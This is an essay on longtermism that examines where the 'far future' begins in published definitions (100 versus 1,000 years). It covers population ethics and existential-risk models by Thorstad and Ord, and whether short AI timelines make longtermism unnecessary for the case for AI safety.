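# Where the Long-Term Future Begins, and Whether Short AI Timelines Make Longtermism Unnecessary for AI Safety

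## What longtermism claims and why it needs a date

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that improving the long-term future is among the main moral tasks of people alive today. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) note in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection of academic papers, that familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty concern the coming decades, or perhaps a century. Longtermists also weigh effects thousands or millions of years from now. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *Longtermism*, dates his proposal of the word to October 2017, when people with this outlook had no better name for themselves than "people interested in x-risk reduction".

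Much of the work that longtermists recommend concerns a near danger. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing grave harm, and many people in the field expect the decisive systems within twenty years, some sooner. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes of his prospects of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse kills him. Wanting to avoid that doesn't require a theory about the next million years. Yet longtermists defend this work with a thesis about the very distant future, so either the thesis adds something to the argument that is easy to miss, or AI safety doesn't need it.

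MacAskill saw early that a person could care a great deal about existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of something equally final) without caring much about the long term, provided the risk this century was high and there was plenty to do about it. This was one of his reasons for wanting the new word "longtermism". People who want AI to move faster have also noticed a mismatch between concern about AI and concern about the long term. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) bases his case on benefits to the billions now alive, and remarks that in his experience people almost never ask about the next billions of years unless the topic is AI.

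### The claim and its three premises

In 2021, MacAskill settled on his current wording of longtermism, that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". Changing "a key moral priority" to "the key moral priority" gives what he calls strong longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) states that thesis as "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". MacAskill deliberately used "longtermism" alone for the more modest claim. Environmentalists say that protecting the environment matters without saying that it always matters most, and he guessed that most people would accept longtermism on the same terms but resist the strong version.

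Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong thesis only for what they regard as the most important decisions, such as how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument does not apply to choosing what to eat for breakfast.

Both versions rest on three premises: future people matter morally, there may be very many of them, and people today can affect how their lives go.

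MacAskill gives a demanding reading of the intuitive premise that future people count. If everyone in a possible world were moved around in time and each person's wellbeing stayed the same, he suggests, the new world would be exactly as good as the old one. People may still favour their own children, or spend ten dollars on a film instead of giving it to charity. But he rules out pure time discounting, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Economists commonly discount in this way at about 1.5% a year. At that rate, one life today outweighs nearly three million lives a thousand years from now, and anything beyond a few centuries has almost no weight.

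Longtermists estimate the number of future people using expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the strong longtermism paper gives a cautious estimate. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think the figure is at least 10^24, because humanity might settle other planets or create conscious digital beings. They concede that a case based on that number alone would depend on tiny probabilities of speculative futures, so they also use 100 trillion in their arguments.

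The premise that people today can affect those lives is the most open to challenge of the three. The predictable effects of most actions fade, and if they always faded fast enough, near-term effects would matter most in every decision, however many people came later. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this "washing out" happens in many cases, but they reply that a few events have consequences that do not fade. Extinction is the clearest example because it is permanent.

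### Why the far future needs a starting point

Someone could accept all three premises and still not know what strong longtermism claims, because "the long-term future" has no obvious beginning. *Introduction to longtermism*, a post for newcomers, takes the long-run future to be the period from now to many thousands of years ahead or further. That is good enough for an introduction, but it would make strong longtermism trivial. Every consequence of every action falls in a period that starts now, so a plan to repair a bridge next year would get all its value from the long-run future, and anyone who cared about consequences would be a strong longtermist.

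Greaves and MacAskill avoid this by cutting time at a threshold date, *t*, which they count from the moment of decision. Everything after *t* is the far future, and everything between the decision and *t* is the near future. They suggest a hundred years; a thousand also appears in the literature. They then add up the value of an option in two parts:

value of an option = value of its effects before *t* + value of its effects after *t*

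The sum is valid only if the two stretches of time can be valued separately, which Greaves and MacAskill adopt as a working assumption. Someone who thinks how good a history is depends on its overall shape, such as whether things get better or worse, could not split it so neatly.

The strong thesis is, roughly, that the best options available do far more good after *t* than before it, so how bold the thesis is depends on where *t* falls. Insecticide-treated bednets, which Greaves and MacAskill use as their standard for doing good in the near term, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If *t* were tomorrow, almost all of that benefit would fall in the far future, and buying bednets would be a longtermist project. If *t* is a hundred years away, a child protected by a net lives nearly her whole life before it, so the benefit counts as near-term. (Greaves and MacAskill leave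 aside the nets' long-run knock-on effects, which nobody knows how to estimate well.) If *t* came after the end of humanity, there would be no human lives left to benefit, and the thesis would be false.

The modest version makes no such comparison, so its boundary can be vaguer. It still needs a boundary, because without one a sensible pension policy would count as longtermist.

The date separates near-future effects from far-future ones, and a single event can have both. An AI catastrophe in 2035 would fall early in the near future on any of the usual definitions. The deaths of the people then alive would be near-future effects, while the absence of everyone who would otherwise have lived after 2135 would be a far-future effect.

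### Catastrophes and AI forecasts

Greaves and Tarsney define an existential catastrophe as premature human extinction or another irreversible outcome about as bad. A global catastrophe kills billions of people, but humanity may recover from it; Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. Nuclear war illustrates the difference. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%. By his figures, humanity would eventually recover from about 98% of such wars, though recovery might take millennia.

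An existential catastrophe can also involve relatively few deaths. Greaves and MacAskill describe a ruler who is the first to obtain superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain) and uses it to crush opposition and keep his ideology in force for as long as civilisation lasts. Such a regime might govern a large population.

Transformative AI is a broader term that covers any AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One example would be systems that could do most scientific research and so fit decades of discovery into a few years. AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI or superintelligence will arrive. A forecaster who expects it by 2032 has short timelines, and one who expects it in 2075 has long ones. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) starts from the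 point that short and long timelines call for different strategies.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate what AI safety spending is worth. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The spending would therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives, about 4,000 times what the bednets achieve. They acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for these assumptions. The 0.1% is deliberately lower than the typical answers in expert surveys, which ranged from 1% to 10%, and the 1% is their own judgement. When they made the estimate, the one major foundation focused on the problem was spending under $30 million a year on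 it, and later spending may achieve less per dollar.

The arithmetic also depends on counting people who do not exist yet and, if the catastrophe happens, never will. They account for nearly all of those 100 lives.

### Whose lives count

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when such people never exist. This is one of the oldest disputes in population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how well they should live. The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) gives a simple example. Lucia and Leo could have had a daughter, Linda, who would have lived happily, but they never meet, so Linda never exists. Would the world have been better with her in it?

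On an impersonal view it would, because good lives count equally whether or not the people who live them already exist. A world without Linda's happy life therefore lacks something of value. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and Linda is not one of them. Derek Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contrasts the impersonal principle "We ought to increase happiness" with the person-affecting principle "It is better to do what affects people for the better." The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a person-affecting principle of this kind. Thornley sums up the person-affecting attitude as caring about improving lives but not about creating good ones.

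Suppose everyone now alive freely chose to have no children and lived contentedly to old age, so that humanity ended with them. On the impersonal view, this could be the worst thing that ever happened, because trillions of good lives would never be lived. Those missing lives are no loss on the person-affecting view, so any objection has to concern the people who did exist, perhaps their loneliness or the failure of their projects.

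"Future people count" can mean that the suffering of people who will live in 2300 matters as much as suffering today, which many people with person-affecting views accept. It can also mean that it matters whether anyone is alive in 2300, and the extinction argument needs this stronger claim. As Thornley writes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, these views typically imply that, all else equal, nobody has to create extra people or make their existence more likely, which preventing extinction does.

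Someone can reject the stronger claim and still accept longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill argue that superintelligence could determine how well people live in a future that will contain people either way, so steering it toward good values matters even to someone indifferent to humanity's size or survival.

Writers on AI often use a stricter person-affecting model in which only people alive now count. Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this stance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares ordinary ageing and disease to a fatal condition, and building superintelligence to risky surgery for it. He often finds even a high risk of catastrophe worth accepting, because people alive today will die anyway without some great advance in medicine. The calculation is very different for an impersonal analyst, who would also count the lives of everyone who might come later.

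In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Thornley, who posts as EJT (2024), thinks that the effective altruism community (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers) probably spends far too much on existential risk if person-affecting views are true, and far too little if they are false. This judgement applies to donors who could fund other good causes. He and Shulman also argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all.

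The threshold date and the arrival of AI raise separate questions. The first is whether the far future begins in a hundred years or a thousand, and whether moving that date would change anyone's priorities. The second is whether short AI timelines make the date irrelevant to AI safety, because the people a catastrophe would kill are already alive. Answering one question does not settle the other. The choice of date might make no practical difference even if the far future supplied most of the reason to worry about AI. The danger to living people might also be reason enough, whatever the date, as several essayists argued in 2022.

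## Where published definitions draw the line

Some published definitions start the far future a hundred years from now, some start it a thousand years from now, and others give no date. The same few people wrote most of them, and they revised the wording several times between 2017 and 2021.

### From Beckstead to the first draft

Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation has an early version. Its main thesis, which Greaves and MacAskill quote in the first draft of their paper, is that what matters most is the general trajectory of our descendants over "the coming millions, billions, and trillions of years". Beckstead gives the length of the period but not its start, and the coming million years start today. His thesis avoids the bridge-repair problem in a different way, because it concerns the overall course of human development, which repairing a bridge does not normally change.

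In October 2017 MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that an action's value depends above all on how it affects "the very long-run future", without saying when that future begins. By July 2019 he had noticed a flaw in this definition. Most of the value of our actions could come from their long-run effects while most of the differences in value between actions come from their short-run effects. Suppose a donor can fund one of two clinics, and each would add a thousand units of value to the far future. One would also add five units this decade, and the other fifteen. Nearly all the value lies in the far future, but the donor should compare the clinics' results this decade. MacAskill thought this focus on short-run effects was contrary to the spirit of longtermism.

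He therefore published a more technical version, worked out with Greaves. They proposed that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is one of a fairly small group of options with the best effects on the very long-run future. "Best" here means best *ex ante*, on the information available to the person deciding. The very long-run future starts at *t*, which MacAskill put at "say, 1000 years" from now.

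For everyday use, MacAskill offered a simpler three-part definition with no date: future people matter as much as people alive today, society currently favours the living, and we should correct this. Strangely, this definition would make longtermism false as soon as society cared enough about the future. He welcomed that, since nobody would need the idea any more. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that it would then be hard to talk about a society in which everyone was a longtermist. MacAskill's 2021 "key moral priority" wording has no date either.

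The first draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* followed in September 2019. Greaves and MacAskill kept the technical formula but gave a looser date, "a surprisingly long time from now (say, 100 or even 1000 years)". They added that people evaluating actions can often "simply ignore" the effects before then, because short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers".

### The two clauses of 2021

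In the June 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill dropped the thousand years and kept "say, 100 years". They also changed the thesis. The old phrase "a wide class of decision situations" had left its scope unclear, as MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, had complained a month earlier. The new thesis covers "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and it has two clauses:

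- **Ranking:** "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
- **Size:** every such option also does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

An option is near-best if its benefit is proportionally close to the largest benefit available. Benefits are measured against a status quo in which the donor wastes the money. If the ranking clause is true, a donor can find the good options by looking at far-future effects first. If the size clause is true, far-future effects account for most of those options' benefit.

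The size clause can hold when the ranking clause fails. Suppose "near-best" means at least 90% of the maximum, "much more" means ten times as much, and a donor has two grants to choose from. Grant A does 100 units of good after *t* and none before it. Grant B does 85 after and 8 before, for a total of 93. Both grants are near-best overall, and both do at least ten times as much good after *t* as before it, so the size clause holds. The ranking clause fails because B's 85 is less than 90% of A's 100. A donor who considered only the good done after *t* would therefore reject B, even though it is near-best overall.

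In the opposite case, the same option is best for both periods. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* gives the example of economic growth, which might be among the best things to promote for both the near term and the long term. Ranking options by their far-future effects would then find the best ones even if those effects were no larger than the near-term ones. Thorstad sets this possibility aside and concentrates on what he calls swamping, where an option's expected long-term benefits exceed the expected short-term effects of every available option. He regards this as the more distinctive and revisionary kind of longtermism.

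Greaves and MacAskill derive their clauses from a single condition, the benefit ratio, which holds when the best far-future benefit available without net near-future harm is many times greater than the best near-future benefit. In the example the ratio is only 100 to 8. If it were 1,000 to 1, no grant could do more than 0.1 units of good before *t*, so a near-best grant would have to do at least 89.9 units after *t*, and the mismatch would almost disappear.

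The ranking clause also requires Greaves and MacAskill to exclude options that do net harm in the near future. Suppose Grant C does 250 units of harm before *t* and 300 units of good after it. Its total is only 50, so A is still the best grant overall. But with C as an option, A is no longer close to the best for the far future. They think the exclusion doesn't weaken their argument.

### Dates in later work

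Other philosophers have used these definitions loosely. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a chapter for general readers, also suggest a hundred years, but write that the exact location of the line "is not important". Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, takes the far future to be more than 1,000 years away, and his mathematical model of how an action's effects fade starts in the year 3022. Greaves and Tarsney place the far future "more than 100 or even 1000 years hence", though they measure the best near-term alternatives over the next hundred years.

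Thorstad sets no date for the start of the long-term future. He keeps the 2019 formula, which he called the "penultimate statement" in a talk on the same paper. He wants to know how many decisions longtermism applies to, and the 2021 version limits the answer in advance. He comes closest to a date when he remarks that longtermists need predictions on a scale of "centuries or millennia".

Greaves and colleagues also give no date in their description of *Essays on Longtermism*. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), their chapter for the volume, Schmidt and Barrett apply the idea to institutions. They ask people to give significant weight to institutions' "very long-term effects", and their definition has no date either.

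| Author and work | Start of the far future | Reason for that date |
|---|---|---|
| Beckstead's 2013 thesis, quoted by Greaves and MacAskill | None; the period lasts millions to trillions of years | None |
| MacAskill, 2019 post, everyday definition | None | None |
| MacAskill, 2019 post, technical definition | "say, 1000 years" | A rule: the earliest date after which priorities stop changing |
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2019 draft | "say, 100 or even 1000 years" | "Surprisingly long" |
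| Greaves and MacAskill, June 2021 | "say, 100 years" | "Surprisingly long" |
| Greaves and colleagues, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, 2021 | "say, a hundred years" | The exact place does not matter |
| MacAskill, November 2021 edit | None | None |
| Tarsney, 2022 | 1,000 years | Detailed prediction is no longer possible |
| Greaves and Tarsney, 2023 | "more than 100 or even 1000 years" | None |
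| Thorstad, *The scope of longtermism* | None | None |
| Greaves and colleagues, description of *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025 | None; contrasts decades with thousands or millions of years | None |

### What the date is for

In his summary of the 2021 paper, Thornley writes that its claims hold "even when" the line is a hundred years away. The paper uses a late date to make the thesis harder to satisfy. Moving the line nearer counts more benefits as far-future, so if far-future benefits dominate with a line at 100 years, they also dominate with any earlier line, provided the option does no net harm between the two dates. A line at 300 years would make the thesis even harder to satisfy.

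A late date also separates longtermism from ordinary concern for one's family. If a couple has a baby in 2026, and their grandchild is born in 2056 and lives to 85, the grandchild will live 70 of those years before 2126. Parents who save for their children and worry about the world their grandchildren will grow up in are therefore concerned almost entirely with the near future.

People in business and politics use "long-term" in their own ways. Greaves and MacAskill observed in 2019 that pundits who take the long view usually mean five or ten years. Jon Behar, commenting on MacAskill's post, noted that there was already a literature on "long-termism" in investment and corporate governance. He thought "ultralongtermist" would convey the timescale better to most people.

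The line also moves with the date of the decision, so the far future starts in 2126 for someone deciding in 2026 and in 2150 for someone deciding in 2050. A flood in 2130 is in the far future for the first person and in the near future for the second. This suits a theory about decisions, because each person compares the options in front of them. It also means that "the far future" does not refer to any fixed group of people or years.

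### Why a hundred years

None of these definitions comes with an argument for choosing 100 years over 50 or 300. The nearest thing to a method is a rule MacAskill proposed in 2019, which is to choose the smallest *t* such that any later date would make little difference to what we prioritise. To apply it, we start with an early date, rank the available projects by their effects after that date, and move the date later until the ranking stops changing much. The answer depends on which projects are available, so it could change as the world does. The rule also assumes that we rank projects by their far-future effects, so it can't help anyone who is still unsure whether those effects should decide the ranking.

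Tarsney gives a reason for having a boundary, but not for putting it at exactly 1,000 years. He distinguishes the far future by our lack of detailed information about it. Economists can forecast next year's growth or crime rates with some skill. About the distant future, we may know only broad trends, such as whether civilisation will spread through space, and nothing about the fluctuations along the way. To keep the model simple, Tarsney also assumes that the longtermist option does no good in its first thousand years.

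Prediction would be an awkward basis for a single date, because it fails at different times for different subjects. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' political and economic forecasts declined toward chance about five years out but remained better than chance. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts more than a century ahead. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody would rationally guide a choice by forecasts beyond "a few centuries at most". The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future* allows guesses about the next hundred years, and maybe the next thousand, but not beyond. Thorstad points out that astronomy is one of the few fields with a good record of prediction over centuries. By this standard, the far future would start much later for asteroid orbits than for politics.

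A calendar year is a simpler boundary. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* compares people born between 2000 and 2100 with the possibly far more numerous people born between 2100 and the year 100,000. The year 2100 works well as an illustration, but as a permanent boundary it would come closer every year, and by 2095 part of the next decade would count as the far future.

A cutoff based on the lifespan of people now alive falls at roughly a hundred years, since almost everybody alive when a decision is made will be dead a century later. This may be why a hundred years feels like a natural cutoff, although none of the definitions in the table is based on lifespans. The two cutoffs would no longer match if medicine greatly extended human life.

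### Dates and people

Even with ordinary lifespans, the hundred-year line does not separate present people from future people. More than ten billion people will be born this century, according to Greaves and colleagues in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, and most of them will live largely or entirely on the near side of the line. For a decision in 2026, there are four cases:

| | Effects before 2126 | Effects after 2126 |
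|---|---|---|
| **People alive in 2026** | A child survives malaria next year | A baby born this year enjoys her 101st birthday |
| **People born later** | A child born in 2040 grows up with clean water | A child born in 2150 grows up under a decent government |

Strong longtermists compare the two columns. Someone who counts only people alive now, as Bostrom does in his model of AI timing, leaves out the bottom row. Such a person would therefore ignore the clean water of 2040, even though it is a near-future benefit.

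If AI caused human extinction in 2035, the near-future loss would include the people killed and, on an impersonal view, the billions who would otherwise have been born before 2126. A "neartermist" who cares equally about everyone in the next hundred years would count both groups, so "near-term" and "present people only" are different positions.

Derek Parfit's example of broken glass gives another way to separate the date of a harm from the person harmed. Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child who was not yet born when it was left. Most people think leaving the glass was wrong, and it seems no less wrong than if the child had already been alive.

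Someone can also be neutral about time and still care only about present people. Greaves had suggested defining longtermism as the view that an outcome has the same intrinsic value whenever it occurs. Michael Plant, in a comment on MacAskill's post, pointed out that this definition would include necessitarians, who think that the only people who matter are those who will exist whatever we do. In practice that means people alive now, but necessitarians still meet the definition because they do not discount anyone for living later. MacAskill already thought the definition too broad, because a person could accept it and still see no point in trying to improve the long term.

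### Ignoring the first century

Critics objected strongly to the 2019 draft's advice to "simply ignore" the first hundred or thousand years. They argued that it gave people permission to treat one another however they liked for a millennium, as long as they did not believe they were raising the risk of extinction. They also argued that it would move money from malaria nets to speculative projects based on made-up probabilities. One critic added that the neglect would never end, because there will always be another thousand years to ignore.

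The main reply is that Greaves and MacAskill were describing a shortcut for ranking options. Two months earlier, MacAskill had described the procedure as looking at long-run effects first, then using short-run effects to choose from the options whose long-run effects are among the very best. Effects in the first century still count in full toward the value of every option, and the shortcut is useful only if it usually leads to the same choice as adding up all the effects.

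The critics still had a point about the wording. Grant C, with 300 units of far-future good and 250 units of near-term harm, would easily make the shortlist, but its near-term effects would then rule it out by a wide margin, which is much more than breaking a tie. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill advised "focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects", and their benefit ratio counts only far-future benefits available without net near-future harm.

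They also never claimed that good far-future effects excuse any conduct. As Thornley explains, their argument from what is best to what people should do applies only when the best actions require comparatively little personal sacrifice and violate no serious moral constraints. Near-term events also affect later ones. A war in the 2030s could weaken international cooperation for generations, so a longtermist has reason to care about it beyond the harm to its victims. Greaves and colleagues make a similar point in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, but they give short-term effects less weight in themselves, writing that these matter "primarily as mediators of long-term effects".

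The 2021 thesis may not imply that every generation should disregard its own next thousand years, because it concerns "agents today" and might not be true of later ones. Greaves and Tarsney note that the standard argument is consistent with a modest shift of resources. Once about 2% of world GDP went to carefully chosen work on technological risks, the best remaining far-future projects might no longer beat the best near-term ones.

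The complaint about malaria nets still stands after all these replies. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* still says that predicted short-run value "should not weigh heavily in our decision-making", and a donor who follows it will probably give her money to something other than nets. Greaves and MacAskill think that other uses of the money would do many times more good, not that nets do little. That comparison depends on their estimates of risk and of the size of the future.

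## How much depends on choosing a hundred years or a thousand

Whether the threshold date matters also depends on those estimates. Greaves and MacAskill treated a hundred years and a thousand as interchangeable in their 2019 draft. For an action that lowers the risk of extinction this century, the choice makes little difference if nearly all of the expected benefit arrives after a thousand years. If most of it arrives after a hundred years but little after a thousand, strong longtermism can be true on one definition and false on the other.

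The benefit of preventing extinction is easy to divide between the near and far future. It consists of all the lives that follow, so each period's share of the benefit is its share of the expected lives.

### A very long future

Greaves and MacAskill take their figures for the size of the future from scenarios by the researcher Toby Newberry. The figure for each scenario is the number of centuries civilisation lasts multiplied by the number of lives it can support per century. "Digital" scenarios include conscious computer-based minds.

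| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The totals differ so much that the largest scenario with any real probability accounts for most of the expected number of lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives by itself, so Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 is modest by their own figures. Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of anything bigger. Their "restricted" estimate, the 100 trillion used earlier, counts only the first row of the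 table.

Even on the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, the choice between a hundred years and a thousand is unlikely to change any practical decision. At ten billion lives a century, the next hundred years hold 10^10 lives, or 0.01% of the total, and the next thousand years hold 0.1%. Far-future lives outnumber near-future ones by about 10,000 to 1 if the long-term future starts in a hundred years, and by about 1,000 to 1 if it starts in a thousand.

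In their 2023 working paper, Greaves and Tarsney put the next century's share much lower, at 0.000001%. They start from 10^16 future lives and place about 10^8 in the next hundred years. But 10^8 is only a hundred million people, and more than ten billion will probably be born this century. With 10^10 lives, the share is 0.0001%, a hundred times their figure. Their point still holds, since even the next thousand years would contain only 0.001% of the lives.

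Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a million years as the typical lifespan of a species and notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that, considering only natural causes of extinction, humanity can expect to last at least another 87,000 years. If humanity lasted 87,000 more years with a steady population, the first century would hold about 0.1% of future lives and the first ten centuries about 1.1%. The first thousand years would hold half of all future lives only if humanity lasted just two thousand years.

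The future could also be small without any catastrophe. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people ever live. If ten billion of them are born in the next hundred years, half to two thirds would be born later, which is at most about twice as many as in the first hundred years. Each generation would be roughly a fifth smaller than the last. After a thousand years, births would fall to about a thousandth of today's number, so almost nobody would live beyond a thousand-year line.

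But this forecast assumes that current trends continue, and strong longtermism depends on expected numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity instead keeps up ten billion lives a century for a million years. That chance adds 10^12 expected lives, more than thirty times the projected total, and nearly all of them are more than a thousand years from now. Thorstad accepts that long-run demography is uncertain, but he objects that people who doubt the projection tend to go straight to assuming a world filled to capacity, ignoring the many possibilities in between.

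### A danger that never falls

The scenarios above leave out the risk of dying early. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Humanity reaches the end of century *i* with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

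Without the first *T* centuries, each term of the series is (1 − r)^T times the corresponding term of the original, so the share of expected value beyond *T* centuries is (1 − r)^T.

| Risk per century | Expected future, in centuries of value | Share beyond 100 years | Share beyond 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9% | 99% |

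At a risk of 20% per century, the choice of date determines whether the far future has more value than the near future. It has four times as much if it starts in a hundred years, and about an eighth as much if it starts in a thousand. Even four times as much is weak support for saying that an option does "much more" good in the far future. Two published estimates are close to 20%. Ord puts existential risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. But these estimates cover only one century, and the model extends them to every century to come.

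Thorstad derives a more surprising result from the same model. Suppose an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through the century by f × r. Getting through is worth this century's value plus that of all the centuries that may follow:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

The gain in the probability of surviving, f × r, times the value of surviving, v/r, is f × v, so the risk cancels out. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century. An action that instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less in a more dangerous world, because each point is worth a hundredth of v/r, which shrinks as r grows.

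How much this weakens the case for AI safety depends on the total risk and on AI's share of it. On the restricted estimate, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI safety spending saves lives at about $1 each. They assume a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe this century, and that the spending removes 1% of that chance. If we keep those assumptions but put the total risk at 20% in every century, the spending removes only one part in 20,000 of the total risk. With ten billion lives in a century, that is worth 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each, which is only twice as good as bednets. But someone who puts the total risk at 20% probably thinks AI is a large part of it. If AI accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points, the same spending is worth 50 million lives, at $20 each.

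Reducing risk is worth more if the future improves, but the gain is smaller than one might expect. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth half the first century's value instead of a tenth. The share of value beyond a thousand years rises from 11% to 32%, so the choice of date still matters. Thorstad calculates that even an action that removed a tenth of the risk in every century for ever would be worth only five ninths of one century if the risk started at 20%.

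### Whether the danger will fall

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay at 20%. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to manage it. Those that get through may be safe for a very long time.

*High risk, low reward* includes a model of this too. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1%. An action that removes a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by 2 percentage points. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century, and the safe period after that is worth about 999 centuries. The action is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century when the risk is constant. On these numbers, about 99% of the value of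 the future lies beyond a thousand years, so it again makes little difference whether the long term begins after a hundred years or a thousand.

The action is worth a lot only if the safe period comes soon and is very safe. With ten dangerous centuries instead of two, it is worth 2.8 centuries, and with fifty it is back to a tenth of a century. If the later risk falls only to 1%, the action is worth 1.6 centuries even with two dangerous centuries.

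Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall and finds all of them too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes for "civilizational virtues" such as patience and unity, but Thorstad replies that unity would have a limited effect. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as those countries' governments do. The argument needs a far bigger change than that.

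Another reason is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model implies that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose. Risk would rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments, but he objects that consumption drives risk in the model, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since methods for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it.

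The third reason is settlement of other planets. That would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand this century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars too. Tarsney, who finds the time of perils plausible but speculative, adds that a hundred years ago hardly anyone could have imagined the risks that now worry people most, and new ones may replace them.

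Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage the other risks. This possibility is important here because people who expect superintelligence soon often expect it either to cause a catastrophe or to make later ones much less likely. If they are right, the dangerous period is short.

Another reply doesn't depend on explaining how the risk would fall. Nobody knows the long-run risk, and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Modest doubt is enough to change the result. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk is 20% in every century and gives 1% to its being 0.1% in every century. The expected future is then 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 999, or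 about 14 centuries, of which about 10 come from the low-risk possibility. About 94% of the value lies beyond a hundred years and 74% beyond a thousand. Even if the long-term future starts after a thousand years, most of the expected value comes before it only for people who are very confident that the risk will stay high.

The response to Thorstad also questions how high a constant risk would be. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought was at least ten times too high. The share of the value that lies beyond a thousand years is 37% at Stern's rate and 90% at a tenth of that rate.

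### Influence that fades

The choice of date could matter even if humanity survives for a very long time, because the predictable effects of present actions might wash out too soon. Greaves and MacAskill accept this "washing-out hypothesis" for some decisions, but not for actions that change the chance of entering a persistent state (one that lasts extremely long), such as extinction.

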